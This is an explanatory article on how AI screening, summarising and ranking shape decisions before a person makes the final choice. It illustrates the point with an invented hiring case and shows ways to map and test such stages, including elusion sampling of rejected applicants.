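# When AI shapes choices before people see them: the concern and how to assess it

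## What it means for AI to shape a decision before people see it

Organisations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare decisions that people then make. Software sorts job applications, ranks search results, groups letters from the public by theme and drafts briefings for officials. The concern is that these earlier steps can settle much of the outcome, so the person who makes the final choice may have little influence over it. Scholars of organisations and voting worked out most of the reasoning behind this concern decades before anyone used AI this way, and their work also helps explain when the concern is misplaced.

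In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a firm advertises one job and receives 1,000 applications. An AI system processes them all and passes 60 to a recruiter. The recruiter shortlists 12, and a manager interviews them and hires one. The manager decided whom to hire, but it is much less clear who decided about the 940 people whose applications the recruiter never opened.

How much each step influenced who got the job depends on what would have happened without that step, which nobody in the firm can see directly. Counting rejections does not measure this. Of the 999 people who did not get the job, the AI system turned away 940, the recruiter 48 and the manager 11. The shares are more even if we look at how far each step narrowed the field. The AI system cut it by a factor of about 17, the recruiter by 5 and the manager by 12. And if none of the 940 would have come close to getting the job,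 whoever read their applications, the AI system had no influence on who got it.

The *final decision* is the last recorded choice, here the manager's hire. An *upstream stage* is any earlier step that fixes which options, criteria or facts the decider will see. The *option set* is the options that reach the person deciding, which here means 60 for the recruiter and 12 for the manager. A *filter* is a step that removes options so that people at later stages never see them. *Framing* is how a summary or label describes an option, as distinct from what the option contains. For example, "left three jobs in five years" and "has experience at three firms" can describe the same career. *Agenda control* is power over a result that comes from choosing which options reach the deciders.

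### Choosing is the last of several stages

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a social scientist and a founder of AI research, divided decision making into three stages: intelligence, design and choice. As *Opening up Decision Making* (Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues, 1995) summarises them, people reduce confusing signals to a diagnosis of the problem in the intelligence stage, develop possible solutions in the design stage, and pick one in the choice stage. In the hiring example, the firm is in the intelligence stage when it concludes that it needs a new analyst rather than, say, better software. It is in the design stage when it writes the criteria and assembles candidates. The manager's interviews are part of the choice stage, and by then the first two stages have fixed which candidates the manager can choose from.

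Simon returned to this division late in his career, in a report with Dantzig and colleagues (1987) on research into decision making. They classed fixing agendas, setting goals and designing courses of action as problem solving, and reserved "decision making" for evaluating and choosing. By these definitions, a firm can truthfully claim that people do all of its decision making even when software does most of the problem solving.

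Langley and colleagues set out the stage model in order to criticise it. Many decisions, they argue, have no identifiable moment of choice, and tracing one back through an organisation is like tracing a wave back into the ocean. They have a point, since the manager may have settled on a candidate ten minutes into an interview, or had someone in mind before the firm advertised. That is a good reason to define the final decision by the record rather than by anyone's state of mind. It also makes the concern about upstream stages harder to dismiss, because if influence spreads along the whole process, a rule that keeps a human at the last step protects less than it appears to.

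### Conclusions that travel without their evidence

An earlier stage can also keep every option but change what the decider knows about them. March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, first published in 1958, called one form of this "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences without the evidence. The recipient then has little way to judge whether the inferences are right, and whoever summarised the evidence gains influence. Organisations cannot do without this, because dividing up the work would be pointless if everyone had to read everything again.

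Suppose the AI system sends the recruiter a name and a match score of 87 out of 100. The score may rest on a job title that usually implies a skill the applicant never mentioned. Anyone reading the application would have noticed the gap, but the recruiter can't see it from the score. *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), which proposes storing an organisation's judgements together with their grounds, describes a further problem that grows over time, which is that nobody can tell whether a conclusion still stands without the evidence and doubts behind it.

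Recent experiments suggest that language models absorb uncertainty much as March and Simon described. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports a study that passed texts repeatedly from one AI system to another and tracked which pieces of information survived. Two-thirds of the pieces disappeared within the first 20 passes. Few hiring processes involve 20 passes, so that figure does not carry over to hiring, but the order of the losses is more relevant. Hedges, quotations and qualifiers disappeared quickly, while places, organisations and key figures persisted. Returning the text to a human at the end did not restore the lost information.

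A single summary can have a similar effect. In *Thinking Through Signs* (2026), three AI systems each cut three academic texts to a quarter of their length. Without special instructions, two of the systems produced fluent, broadly accurate accounts, but neither marked which arguments it had compressed or which examples it had dropped. The smoother of the two, which wrote in continuous prose, gave "a false impression of comprehensive coverage". The third system, given detailed instructions, produced a structured guide for checking claims against the original. Three texts are a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests that the missing warnings are partly due to how people set the systems up.

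### Power over what reaches the decider

Uncertainty absorption can occur without anyone having a personal motive to influence the decision. Political scientists reached a related idea by studying conflict. The classic statement is Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's 1962 article "Two Faces of Power". Many of their colleagues studied power by picking out contested decisions and recording who won. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses disputes that never come up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent, perhaps for fear of seeming disloyal. The minutes would show no conflict, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that nobody had exercised power.

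An auditor who studies only how the manager chose among 12 candidates makes the same mistake. But in the disputes that interested Bachrach and Baratz, somebody usually gained when an issue wasn't raised, whereas a filter can keep people off a shortlist without anyone in the firm wanting to exclude them.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives an exact model of agenda control, a phrase that RAND researchers have since applied to AI. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind American school districts, where officials propose a budget and residents vote for or against it. Only the official, called the setter, may make proposals. If the voters reject the proposal, a fallback set by law takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

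The model works just as well with one voter. Suppose a decider's ideal level of spending is 50, the existing level is 20 and the setter wants 90. The decider prefers whatever lies closer to 50, so will accept anything between 20 and 80. The setter knows this and proposes just under 80, which the decider approves because it is very slightly better than 20. (Romer and Rosenthal count a tie as approval, which makes the answer exactly 80.) Nobody has deceived the decider, who holds a full veto and uses it rationally. Yet spending ends up almost as far from the decider's ideal as before, and the setter has taken nearly all the benefit of the change.

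In general, a decider whose ideal is *m* accepts anything up to 2*m* − *q* when the fallback *q* is below *m*. The setter gets that amount or its own ideal, whichever is smaller. In the next table, the decider's ideal stays at 50 and the setter's at 90 while the fallback changes, and ties count as approval.

| Fallback if the decider refuses | Highest level the decider accepts | Result | Distance from the decider's ideal |
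|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| 35 | 65 | 65 | 15 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

The worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract. Some budget reforms try to discipline agencies by making every programme start again from zero. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a fallback of zero instead gives the agency more power when legislators could not bear to lose its programme.

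A rule change in Oregon later made it possible to test this. Before 1987, if voters in a school district there rejected the proposed levy, the district often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's nominal amount. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

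In the hiring case, the manager's fallback is to reject all 12 candidates and leave the post empty. That is a poor option if the team urgently needs someone, and the manager will then accept a weaker candidate than they would have picked from the full pool. So a firm could strengthen the manager's position without changing the filter, by making it easy to ask for another batch from the 940.

The analogy has limits. Rosenthal himself warned in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". It assumes a single proposer with a known aim who knows exactly what the voters want. A screening system has no favourite candidate and does not bargain. Whatever the scoring rewards takes the place of the setter's 90, and it matters only to the extent that it differs from what the manager is looking for. If the setter had wanted 52 instead of 90,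 the decider would have ended up with 52 and had little to complain about. But the manager is worse off than Romer and Rosenthal's voters in one respect, because the manager does not know which candidates are missing, while the voters knew that a budget of 50 was possible and could campaign for it.

Groups that vote repeatedly can lose even the protection of the fallback. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, analyse a setter who makes a proposal in each of several rounds, with the winner of each vote becoming the new fallback. A proposal passes if a *decisive coalition* accepts it, meaning a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In their example, policy z is in force, and the setter prefers w to x, x to y and y to z. One majority prefers y to z, another x to y, and another w to x. The setter proposes y, then x, then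 w, and each proposal passes. Even voters who foresee this approve y, because rejecting it would lead to x in the end and most of them prefer w to x. Ali and colleagues give preferences for three voters that produce this pattern, and all three voters rank w below z, the policy they began with.

This result requires a fixed deadline and enough rounds. It also requires that, for any policy except the setter's favourite, the setter and some majority can agree on a change. A hiring panel could end up worse off than under the fallback in this way if whoever supplied the candidates adapted each new proposal to the last vote, but a lone manager with consistent preferences could not. A filter that runs once does not adapt its proposals like this. An AI assistant that keeps offering new options after each refusal is closer to the setter's role.

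### How this differs from automating the final decision

Much of the worry about automated decisions concerns software making the final decision, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. A firm that let software make the final hire would have to do so knowingly. Somebody would approve the change, probably in writing, and there would be a date when it took effect. Introducing software at an earlier stage rarely leaves such a record. A filter that screens applicants may arrive as a new feature in software the recruiter already uses, and since a manager still does the hiring, nobody in the firm thinks of it as handing anything over.

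In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, who builds AI tools for government, reports having to ensure that decision making "is not delegated" to AI, and argues that this rule assumes the world is simpler than it is. In a public consultation, for example, a government asks for views on a proposed law, thousands of people reply, and somebody must sort the replies by theme. Deciding what a reply is mainly about takes judgement and loses information. The themes then shape how officials describe public opinion, and that description limits which policies look reasonable. Ministers still decide, but different sorting might have given them different policies to choose from.

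An applicant whom software rejects at the last stage can point to an outcome and ask for reasons, but the 940 may receive a standard letter or nothing. The manager and the recruiter can both honestly say they never considered them. However the law treats this, an applicant who wants to appeal will struggle to identify a decision to appeal against.

Care at the final stage also does not make up for what happened earlier. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a common remedy is to train reviewers to be more sceptical. A sceptical manager who goes through all 12 files line by line will catch errors in those files, but not in the applications already rejected. If people instead cut the 1,000 applications to 12 and software picked the winner, people would make 988 of the 999 rejections, compared with 59 under the firm's present arrangement.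 Only the present arrangement has a person making the final choice, but it is not obvious that this makes it the more human process.

### Options judged wrongly and options never seen

The manager may interview an excellent candidate and underrate them, but that mistake leaves evidence, such as interview notes, a colleague who disagreed, or perhaps the candidate's later success at a competitor. The firm has no such evidence about an excellent candidate among the 940 the manager never saw. It will judge its filter by the people who got through, and if they are good, the filter will look good no matter whom it rejected.

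Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants could do the job well, and 45 of them are among the 60 that the AI system passes to the recruiter. The recruiter is pleased that three-quarters of the applications are strong, but never sees the other 55 suitable applicants. Two measures describe that loss, and three others describe how people respond to what they see.

| Term | Meaning | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
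| Recall | The share of all suitable options that a filter lets through | 45 of 100, or 45% |
| Elusion rate | The share of the removed options that should have been kept | 55 of 940, or about 6% |
| Choice shift | The change in how often people choose an option when the AI's output favours it, compared with no AI output | Managers pick a candidate 10% of the time unaided and 25% when the AI system ranks that candidate first: 15 percentage points |
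| Override rate | The share of AI recommendations that the human reviewer rejects | The recruiter turns down 48 of 60 recommended applicants: 80% |
| Seeded error | A known mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it | An unqualified application slipped in among the 60 |

The same filter has a recall of 45%, meaning that it removed more than half of the suitable people, yet its elusion rate of 6% sounds harmless. The elusion rate is low because the 55 suitable applications it removed are a small share of the 940 it removed in total. A high override rate can also mislead, because a recruiter who rejects 80% of the AI system's recommendations looks independent but has no effect on the 940 removed applications.

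Ranking falls between the two kinds of error. If the system ranked all 1,000 applicants and removed none, the recruiter could scroll to number 700. But an option that far down counts as visible only if someone actually scrolls to it.

### The objection that filters have always existed

Everything said so far about software also applies to people. A recruiter with 1,000 applications and no AI does not read them all, since at five minutes each that would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks. The recruiter skims for familiar employers, stops after the first 200, or closes the advertisement early. Civil servants draft the options that ministers choose between. Newspaper editors discard most of what reaches them. Search engines have ranked information for decades, and readers are still generally thought to make up their own minds. Romer and Rosenthal, who found the efficiency of controlled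 agendas "troubling", conceded in the same passage that such agendas seem to minimize the costs of deciding. They also noted that open competition between proposals can fail to produce a stable winner, while a controlled agenda always yields a decision.

The sceptic can also argue that an AI filter may well be better than the human one it replaces. It can process every application in full, even those that arrive on the last afternoon. A firm can rerun it on the same 1,000 files with one criterion altered to see which results change, but no one can run that test on a tired recruiter. Human filtering is also inconsistent. Arguing against the essay's own thesis, benjosaur points out that different officials would draw different conclusions from the same consultation. The software may have given some of the 940 a fuller reading than any employer had before. On this view, no one has ever freely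 surveyed every option, so it is unfair to blame AI when people don't.

Most of this is right. The fact that an AI system removed options before anyone saw them does not establish whether the process got worse, though people often infer that it did. The long history of filters does not show that any particular filter is good, but it does show that the useful test is to compare the AI system with whatever would actually put options in front of the manager without it.

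In the invented firm, suppose the old practice was to read the first 200 applications to arrive. If suitable people are spread evenly through the pile, those 200 contain about 20 of the 100, so even a flawless recruiter would have had a recall of only about 20%. The AI system's 45% is poor in absolute terms but more than twice as good as what it replaced. If the firm could instead afford two recruiters for a week, they might do better than the AI system. An assessor should avoid comparing a filter with an ideal reader who has unlimited hours, because every filter would fail, or with the laziest past practice anyone can remember, because nearly any filter would pass.

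Recall alone is not enough to compare the two methods either. Reading only the first 200 applications is crude, but the people it drops have little in common except that they applied late, while a filter with better recall may drop the same kind of person every time. benjosaur therefore suggests comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without AI, since one surprising result could be noise. That seems right for judging results, but it is a less complete measure of human control. A system that reproduced the old distribution exactly would still have replaced people in making the choices, and the firm would notice only when it wanted a different outcome.

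The same essay suggests that no comparison is needed when a step involves no judgement, meaning that everyone doing it properly would do it the same way. Automating such a step takes nothing away from the people downstream. Forwarding a report to the right inbox is one example. Removing applicants who lack a licence that the law requires for the post comes close, provided the system reads the licence field correctly. Picking "the 60 strongest" requires a lot of judgement.

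### What may be new

The first reason to doubt that AI merely continues an old practice is that filtering with AI costs almost nothing, so it spreads to places that had no filter before. A firm with 40 applicants used to read 40 applications. If it now reads only the top 10, the realistic alternative is a person reading everything, and the argument that filtering has always happened is no longer convincing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, and the number has grown since. Use exceeded half the population in some countries and probably stayed below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Because these figures cover every kind of use, they indicate how many people now have the means to filter but are a poor guide to how many decisions are filtered.

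A second possible difference arises when many organisations use the same model. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of getting past the first screen at each of ten firms. If the ten screens work independently, the chance of failing all of them is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. If all ten firms run the same system with the same criteria, the result is the same at every firm and the chance of failing everywhere is 70%, even though no single firm's filter is any worse. Real cases lie between these extremes because jobs and firms' instructions differ, and how close they are to the second has to be measured. Human recruiters share prejudices too, but their quirks differ between offices, and an applicant can benefit from that variety.

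The third difference is where the criteria come from. A firm that asks a language model to find the strongest applicants may not have defined "strongest". The model will then apply a standard that came from its training, which nobody at the firm wrote and perhaps nobody at the developer intended. Recruiters also use standards they cannot fully put into words, so the difference is one of degree, but a manager can argue with a recruiter, and over the years they learn each other's blind spots. When many institutions rely on criteria that nobody chose, this is one route to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over their institutions without any single moment of takeover. The problem is easier to address within one firm, where the manager can write down what the job needs and someone can check whether the 60 applications that reached the manager were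 chosen on that basis.

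## Mapping where options are added, removed and described

Before testing any part of a decision process, an assessor needs to know where its options and criteria came from. To find out, the assessor maps one decision in a table, with a row for each stage from the first description of what was needed to the final decision.

It helps to choose a decision that has already happened, such as the firm's last hire, because people who are asked about "our hiring process" may simply recite the written procedure. The assessor starts from the record of the final decision and works backwards, asking at each stage who or what supplied the material. Each row needs four entries:

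- how many options entered the stage and how many left it
- who set the criterion
- what the log keeps, including anything about options that went no further
- what the next person sees

In the invented firm, this exercise uncovers two stages that nobody had mentioned. Before the firm advertised the job, the recruiter pasted notes from a call with the manager into a chatbot, which drafted the requirements. After shortlisting, the recruiter had the same chatbot write a half-page profile of each of the 12 candidates.

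| Stage | Options in and out | Who set the criterion | What the log keeps | What the next person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot drafts the requirements | None yet | The chatbot, from the recruiter's notes | Nothing | Six requirements |
| AI system screens applications | 1,000 in, 60 out | The chatbot's requirements and the vendor's scoring rules | A score for all 1,000 | 60 applications with match scores |
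| Recruiter shortlists | 60 in, 12 out | The recruiter | A reason for each rejection | 12 applications |
| Chatbot writes profiles | 12 in, 12 out | Nobody, beyond a one-line prompt | Nothing | 12 profiles with the applications attached |
| Manager interviews and hires | 12 in, 1 out | The manager | Interview notes | One name |

The last column matters as much as the head counts. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) mapped recruitment at a municipality that was considering an AI tool to interview candidates by chat and score their answers. Under the existing process, recruiters and the hiring manager scored applications separately, then met to agree on a shortlist. The scores ran only from 1 to 4, which was enough because the scorers brought their own impressions to the meeting.

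Brännström and colleagues compared three plans for using the tool in hiring. The most limited plan used it only to take in applications and remove people who failed a hard requirement. A more extensive plan kept the meeting but replaced the separate human scores with the tool's ranking. The most extensive plan dropped the meeting and used a cut-off on the AI scores to decide who went on to tests and interviews. The hiring manager made the final choice under every plan. Everyone who met the hard requirements reached the meeting under the first two plans, so head counts alone would not distinguish them. But under the second plan, the people at the meeting had no judgements of their own to set against the ranking. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so the study compared designs and did not measure effects.

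*AI-Decision Checkpoints for AI-Augmented Business Process Management* (2026) recommends making a similar record before an organisation adds AI to an existing process. The record covers the part of the process that AI would replace or support, the people and IT systems involved, the points where control passes from one to another, and the inputs and outputs. However, it starts from a normative model, which describes how the process is supposed to run. Designers can work from that model, but auditors need a record of what people actually did.

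### Five things an AI system can do to a set of options

Next to each stage where AI is involved, the assessor should note which of five operations it performs.

*Setting criteria* means deciding what counts as a good option, as the chatbot did when it turned the recruiter's notes into six requirements. *Removing* takes options out, as a filter does. *Ranking* puts options in order and keeps them all. *Summarising* replaces an option, or a body of evidence, with a shorter description. *Proposing* adds options that nobody had put forward, such as people who never applied but whose online profiles match the job.

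One product can do several of these. The municipality's tool removed candidates who failed hard requirements and ranked the rest. The vendor and the municipality jointly wrote the interview template it ran on, which fixed the questions, the scoring models and the weight of each score. Writing that template therefore meant setting criteria, although it might look like routine configuration.

The effect of an operation can also depend on how people use the output. A ranking works as a filter if the recruiter always stops at number 60. An assistant that proposes three policy options to a busy official adds three options but may in practice exclude all others. So the assessor should record which operation the software performs and then ask what people usually do with the output.

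### Automating some stages and leaving others to people

Researchers who study automation often use a different division. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the invented firm, software gathers the applications, AI does much of the analysis, a manager selects the person to hire, and software sends the rejection letters. The question of whether "the process" is automated therefore has no single answer. The paper also stresses that automation changes the work people do, as well as taking over some of it.

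Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate the analysis stage when they meant only to support it. Many systems open with a recommendation, so the person starts from the AI's conclusion and works backwards to judge whether it makes sense. A designer could instead have the AI present evidence for and against several possibilities without recommending one, or have it only ask questions that prompt the person to think. The paper's argument is conceptual and not based on an experiment, so it does not establish how common accidental automation is. An assessor can still use it to ask whether the person forms any view of the options before seeing the AI's.

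An assessor who applies the four stages only once, to the whole process, can misclassify parts of it. The firm would probably class its AI filter as analysis, because the manager selects a candidate later. But for each of the 940 rejected applicants, software gathered the information, analysed it, selected a decision and acted on it. Applying all four stages separately to every row of the map avoids this mistake and shows that the filter is automatic throughout, even though the whole process ends with a human choice.

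### What recruiters report about their own control

A recruiter's use of a chatbot may not appear in any document, so somebody has to ask about it. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black of New York University interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. They found people involved in hiring through active job advertisements on LinkedIn and messaged 560 of them. Of these, 41 expressed interest and 19 took part. The other three participants were a professional acquaintance and two people found through referrals.

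The researchers messaged only people who had used generative AI in hiring, in their current job or a recent one. Participants worked in eight industries, and those who reported their years of experience had between one and 27. Each interview lasted about an hour. To reduce memory errors, the researchers encouraged participants to reconstruct their most recent hire.

In many of these accounts, AI was used well before anyone compared candidates. One recruitment director said he recorded conversations with hiring managers about a job and had Google's Gemini model transcribe them and pull out themes. His team then used AI to produce interview questions and scoring rubrics, with little further editing. Other participants used AI to summarise CVs and interviews. One put AI summaries of interviews into the file for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

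Some participants also let AI screen out job candidates. One recruiter described her office's screening tool as "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check whom it filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, whom she could move to interview "almost blindly".

Despite this, participants overwhelmingly felt that they controlled their hiring decisions. The director whose team built its rubrics with AI said "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring". The recruiter with the agent felt in control because she remained responsible and the agent did only what she told it to. Surati and colleagues conclude that generative AI had become an "invisible architect" of hiring, supplying the criteria and information behind choices that recruiters regarded as their own.

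The director also described a case where this went wrong, when his team used an AI-written rubric without reviewing it. Nobody noticed that item seven did not belong, and staff later asked him whether they should have questioned candidates about it. According to Surati and colleagues, the rubric led to inappropriate rankings.

How much control these recruiters had lost is debatable. Someone who tells an assistant what to look for, and answers for the result, controls the work in an ordinary sense. The recruiter's claim about her agent would be convincing if she had written its criteria and sometimes checked the candidates it rejected. The team with the rubric is much harder to defend, because they did not know what one of their own criteria was.

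Many participants had little say in whether to use AI. Some had company targets for using it, and others feared falling behind competitors. Several were trying to cope with a flood of applications they believed candidates had produced with AI. One participant said AI saved 60% of the day, but the reported gains were mostly modest, and some participants worried about losing skills. Some recruiters also distrusted polished CVs, and so went back to relying more on gut instinct and judgements of cultural fit. An assessor should look for this too, because it adds a human criterion that probably isn't recorded in any log.

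Surati and colleagues also catalogued the AI features in hiring software, mostly in products their participants had mentioned. They divided recruitment into job design, sourcing, screening, interviewing and making an offer, and found AI features at every stage except the offer. A rule that only stopped AI from making the final offer would leave all of these features in place.

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because only about 3% of the people the researchers messaged took part, and people who did not use generative AI were ineligible. Participants described their own behaviour from memory, and three withheld details because of company policy. The researchers neither watched anyone hire nor compared hires made with and without AI, so they could only infer the gap between felt and actual control from what participants said about their work. The interviews are good evidence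 of where AI can enter a hiring process, but measuring how much it changes choices requires experiments, such as those on hiring recommendations.

### How much each stage narrows the field

With the head counts in place, an assessor can work out how much of the narrowing happened at each stage. The factors by which the three stages cut the field, about 17, 5 and 12, multiply to 1,000. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each stage gets a share of the total:

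share of narrowing = log(options in ÷ options out) ÷ log(1,000)

We can also count how many times each stage halved the field. Getting from 1,000 applicants to one takes about ten halvings.

| Stage | Options in and out | Halvings | Share of the narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1,000 to 60 | 4.1 | 41% |
| Recruiter | 60 to 12 | 2.3 | 23% |
| Manager | 12 to 1 | 3.6 | 36% |

These percentages are only an illustration, and they do not measure influence. If the recruiter would have picked the same 12 people from all 1,000 applications, the AI system did 41% of the narrowing but changed only the recruiter's workload. The chatbot's profiles removed none of the 12 candidates, but a flattering profile could still have led the manager to hire one candidate instead of another. The chatbot's draft requirements are also credited with none of the narrowing, although they affected every later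 stage.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a more general measure. It starts with how uncertain the outcome is, and asks what fraction of that uncertainty remains for someone who knows everything the automation did. That fraction is the human share:

human share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome, Y is everything the automation produced, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A share of 1 means the outcome does not depend on the automation, and a share of 0 means the automation determines it completely.

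In the hiring case, suppose all 1,000 applicants start with an equal chance. The uncertainty about who will get the job is then about 10 bits, one for each halving of the pool. If the 60 who pass the filter also have equal chances, 5.9 bits remain for someone who knows who passed. The human share is 59%, the recruiter's 23% plus the manager's 36%. The narrowing figures therefore match Douer and Meyer's measure if every applicant starts with the same chance.

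Real applicants do not all start with the same chance. If everyone knew from the start that only those 60 could get the job, the uncertainty would be 5.9 bits both before and after the filter. The human share would rise to 100%, although the filter would still have removed 940 people.

Even the more general measure cannot distinguish independent agreement from copying. A recruiter who reads every application and independently reaches the AI system's verdict each time gets a human share of zero, the same as a recruiter who copies the verdicts. Telling them apart requires finding out what each recruiter would have decided without the AI system.

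People can sometimes judge their own contribution fairly well. In two laboratory experiments, Douer and Meyer (2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*) had participants sort items into two classes with help from automated systems of differing ability. The predictions of their theoretical model correlated strongly with both how much participants contributed and how much they felt they had contributed. The predictions were wrong only when participants who were poor at the task relied too little on a much better system, and so took on more responsibility than was best.

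If the New York researchers are right, recruiters judge their own contribution less accurately than the laboratory participants did. One possible reason is that the participants knew which information came from the system, whereas a recruiter who scores candidates against an AI-written rubric may not think of the rubric as AI output.

### How a map goes wrong

Copying the vendor's diagram is a mistake. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), a companion paper on the municipality, describes how Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang built their own map. To understand the tool, they read the vendor's documentation, watched a live demonstration and held four interviews, two with the vendor's staff and two with municipal employees who had encountered the tool as job candidates elsewhere. They held ten more interviews about the municipality's own process. The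 researchers sketched the flow of information as people talked, turned the sketches into a formal model, and assigned each step to a responsible person or system. They then looked for where errors could enter and whom those errors might harm.

The vendor said the tool would support recruiters, who would make the decisions. Recruiters could open each candidate's answers and scores, but they could not edit a score or change the ranking. Disagreeing with the tool therefore took much more work than accepting its order, especially when there were many candidates.

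The researchers also found that outsourced human assessors scored a minority of the interviews. These assessors read the whole interview, while the AI models scored one answer at a time. The recruiters' interface did not show which candidates had received human scores. The vendor's tests had found no detectable gender or ethnic bias in its most used scoring models, but its tests and risk management did not fully cover the human assessors. Someone working only from a diagram of the AI models could have missed the human assessors.

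An organisation's own documents can mislead in the same way. The municipality had extensive written guidance on treating candidates fairly, but practice varied with the kind of job. It relied on self-recorded video interviews for jobs with many applicants and used a collaborative evaluation in several steps for executive jobs. Brännström and colleagues made a separate model for each process.

Maps can also miss unofficial chatbot use, sometimes called "shadow AI". A list of approved software would not show that the recruiter in the invented firm pasted notes into a chatbot. Surati and colleagues chose a conversational style of interview partly because they hoped it would encourage candour about unofficial tools. An assessor can borrow several of their questions: which model people used, whether the account was personal or belonged to the business, what information they gave the model, what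 they did with the output, and whether an AI output had ever changed someone's impression of a candidate. Staff will probably answer more openly if the assessor explains that the aim is to map the work and that nobody will be punished for breaking a software policy.

The third common error is starting the map too late. If the map of the invented firm began when applications arrived, the six requirements would look like a fixed part of the job. Suppose the manager had said on the call that experience with a particular database "would be nice", and the chatbot had made it a requirement. The AI filter could then apply the requirement perfectly and still remove people the manager would have wanted to meet, and testing whether it follows its criteria would not reveal the problem. The map therefore has to start with the person who first said what was needed, and use that person's own words if they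 were recorded.

### Choosing which stages to test first

Few organisations can test every stage at once. They should check the criteria before running any test, because the check may take only a few minutes and later test results depend on it. In the invented firm, the manager reads the six requirements and crosses out any that the job does not need.

For each remaining stage, the assessor then asks whether the next person can see what the stage left out or changed, and whether someone who knows the job wrote or approved the criterion it used. The stages to test first are those where both answers are no. If several are equally worrying, it makes sense to start with the one that is easiest to test. How much a stage narrows the options should not determine the order, because a stage can remove hundreds of options without changing the result, or determine the result without removing any.

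By this rule, the AI filter comes first, because the recruiter cannot see the 940 applications it removed and nobody in the firm had approved the requirements or the vendor's scoring rules when it ran. The chatbot's profiles come next. The manager can check them against the attached applications, but nobody set a standard for what they should include. The recruiter's shortlisting also gets one "no", because the manager does not see the 48 rejected applications. It comes after the profiles because testing it properly would require a second person to judge all 60 applications, whereas comparing the 12 profiles with their applications would take an afternoon.

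A missing log can delay this work. The manager's files contain the chatbot's profiles but not the prompts that produced them, so the recruiter should start saving both. The firm has the filter's score for every applicant and can begin testing the filter with the 940 people the firm has already turned away.

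## Testing what an AI filter leaves out

The firm kept the 940 applications that its AI filter removed, so someone can still read them. Reading them all would take about 78 hours at five minutes each, and the firm bought the filter to avoid that work. Reading a random sample takes far less time and still gives an estimate of how many suitable people the filter turned away. Lawyers already check filtered-out documents this way.

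### How lawyers test a discard pile

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the dispute. A company with hundreds of thousands of emails will use software to discard most of them unread, and its opponent will want to know what was discarded. The company's lawyers therefore do elusion testing, in which they read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones.

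A patent dispute between two companies, Deal Genius and O2COOL, shows how a low elusion rate can mislead. Philip Favro, whom the court had appointed to handle their disagreements over documents, described the test in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (2023). Deal Genius had filtered its emails with keyword searches, not AI, but the arithmetic is the same. It sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The discard pile had grown to 662,502 documents, so Favro estimated that about 530 relevant ones remained in it. The latest round of searches had produced only 54. Because the estimate rests on two documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

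One further keyword search turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which had appeared in the sample. Favro thought this raised doubts about the test, since the pile held so many irrelevant emails, but even a perfect random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times out of ten. Random samples are good for estimating totals, but finding particular rare items takes targeted searches. The firm can sample at random for the estimate, then review the rejected applicants with, say, career breaks or unusual job titles.

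The people who judge the sample should not know what the filter decided. *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost In re Broiler Chicken*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the court's protocol in litigation over chicken prices. The protocol mixed 500 documents that human reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that software had excluded before anyone read them. An expert on the case then judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from.

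The firm could mix 100 of the rejected applications with the 60 that passed, remove the match scores, and give them all to one of the manager's colleagues, someone who knows the job and hasn't seen any of the applications. The colleague should use the manager's corrected version of the requirements, not the chatbot's draft.

Rereading the 60 is useful too. ACEDS warns in *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* that sampling only the discarded documents can overestimate recall, the share of all suitable items that the filter let through. The estimate depends on how many of the items that passed were suitable, and the people who counted those may have been too generous. *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023), a set of guidelines that Bruce Hedin drafted for The Future Society and the engineering body IEEE, also requires a sample from each side of the filter.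 The default is 400 documents from those that passed and 6,000 from those that a keyword search excluded.

### From a sample to an estimate

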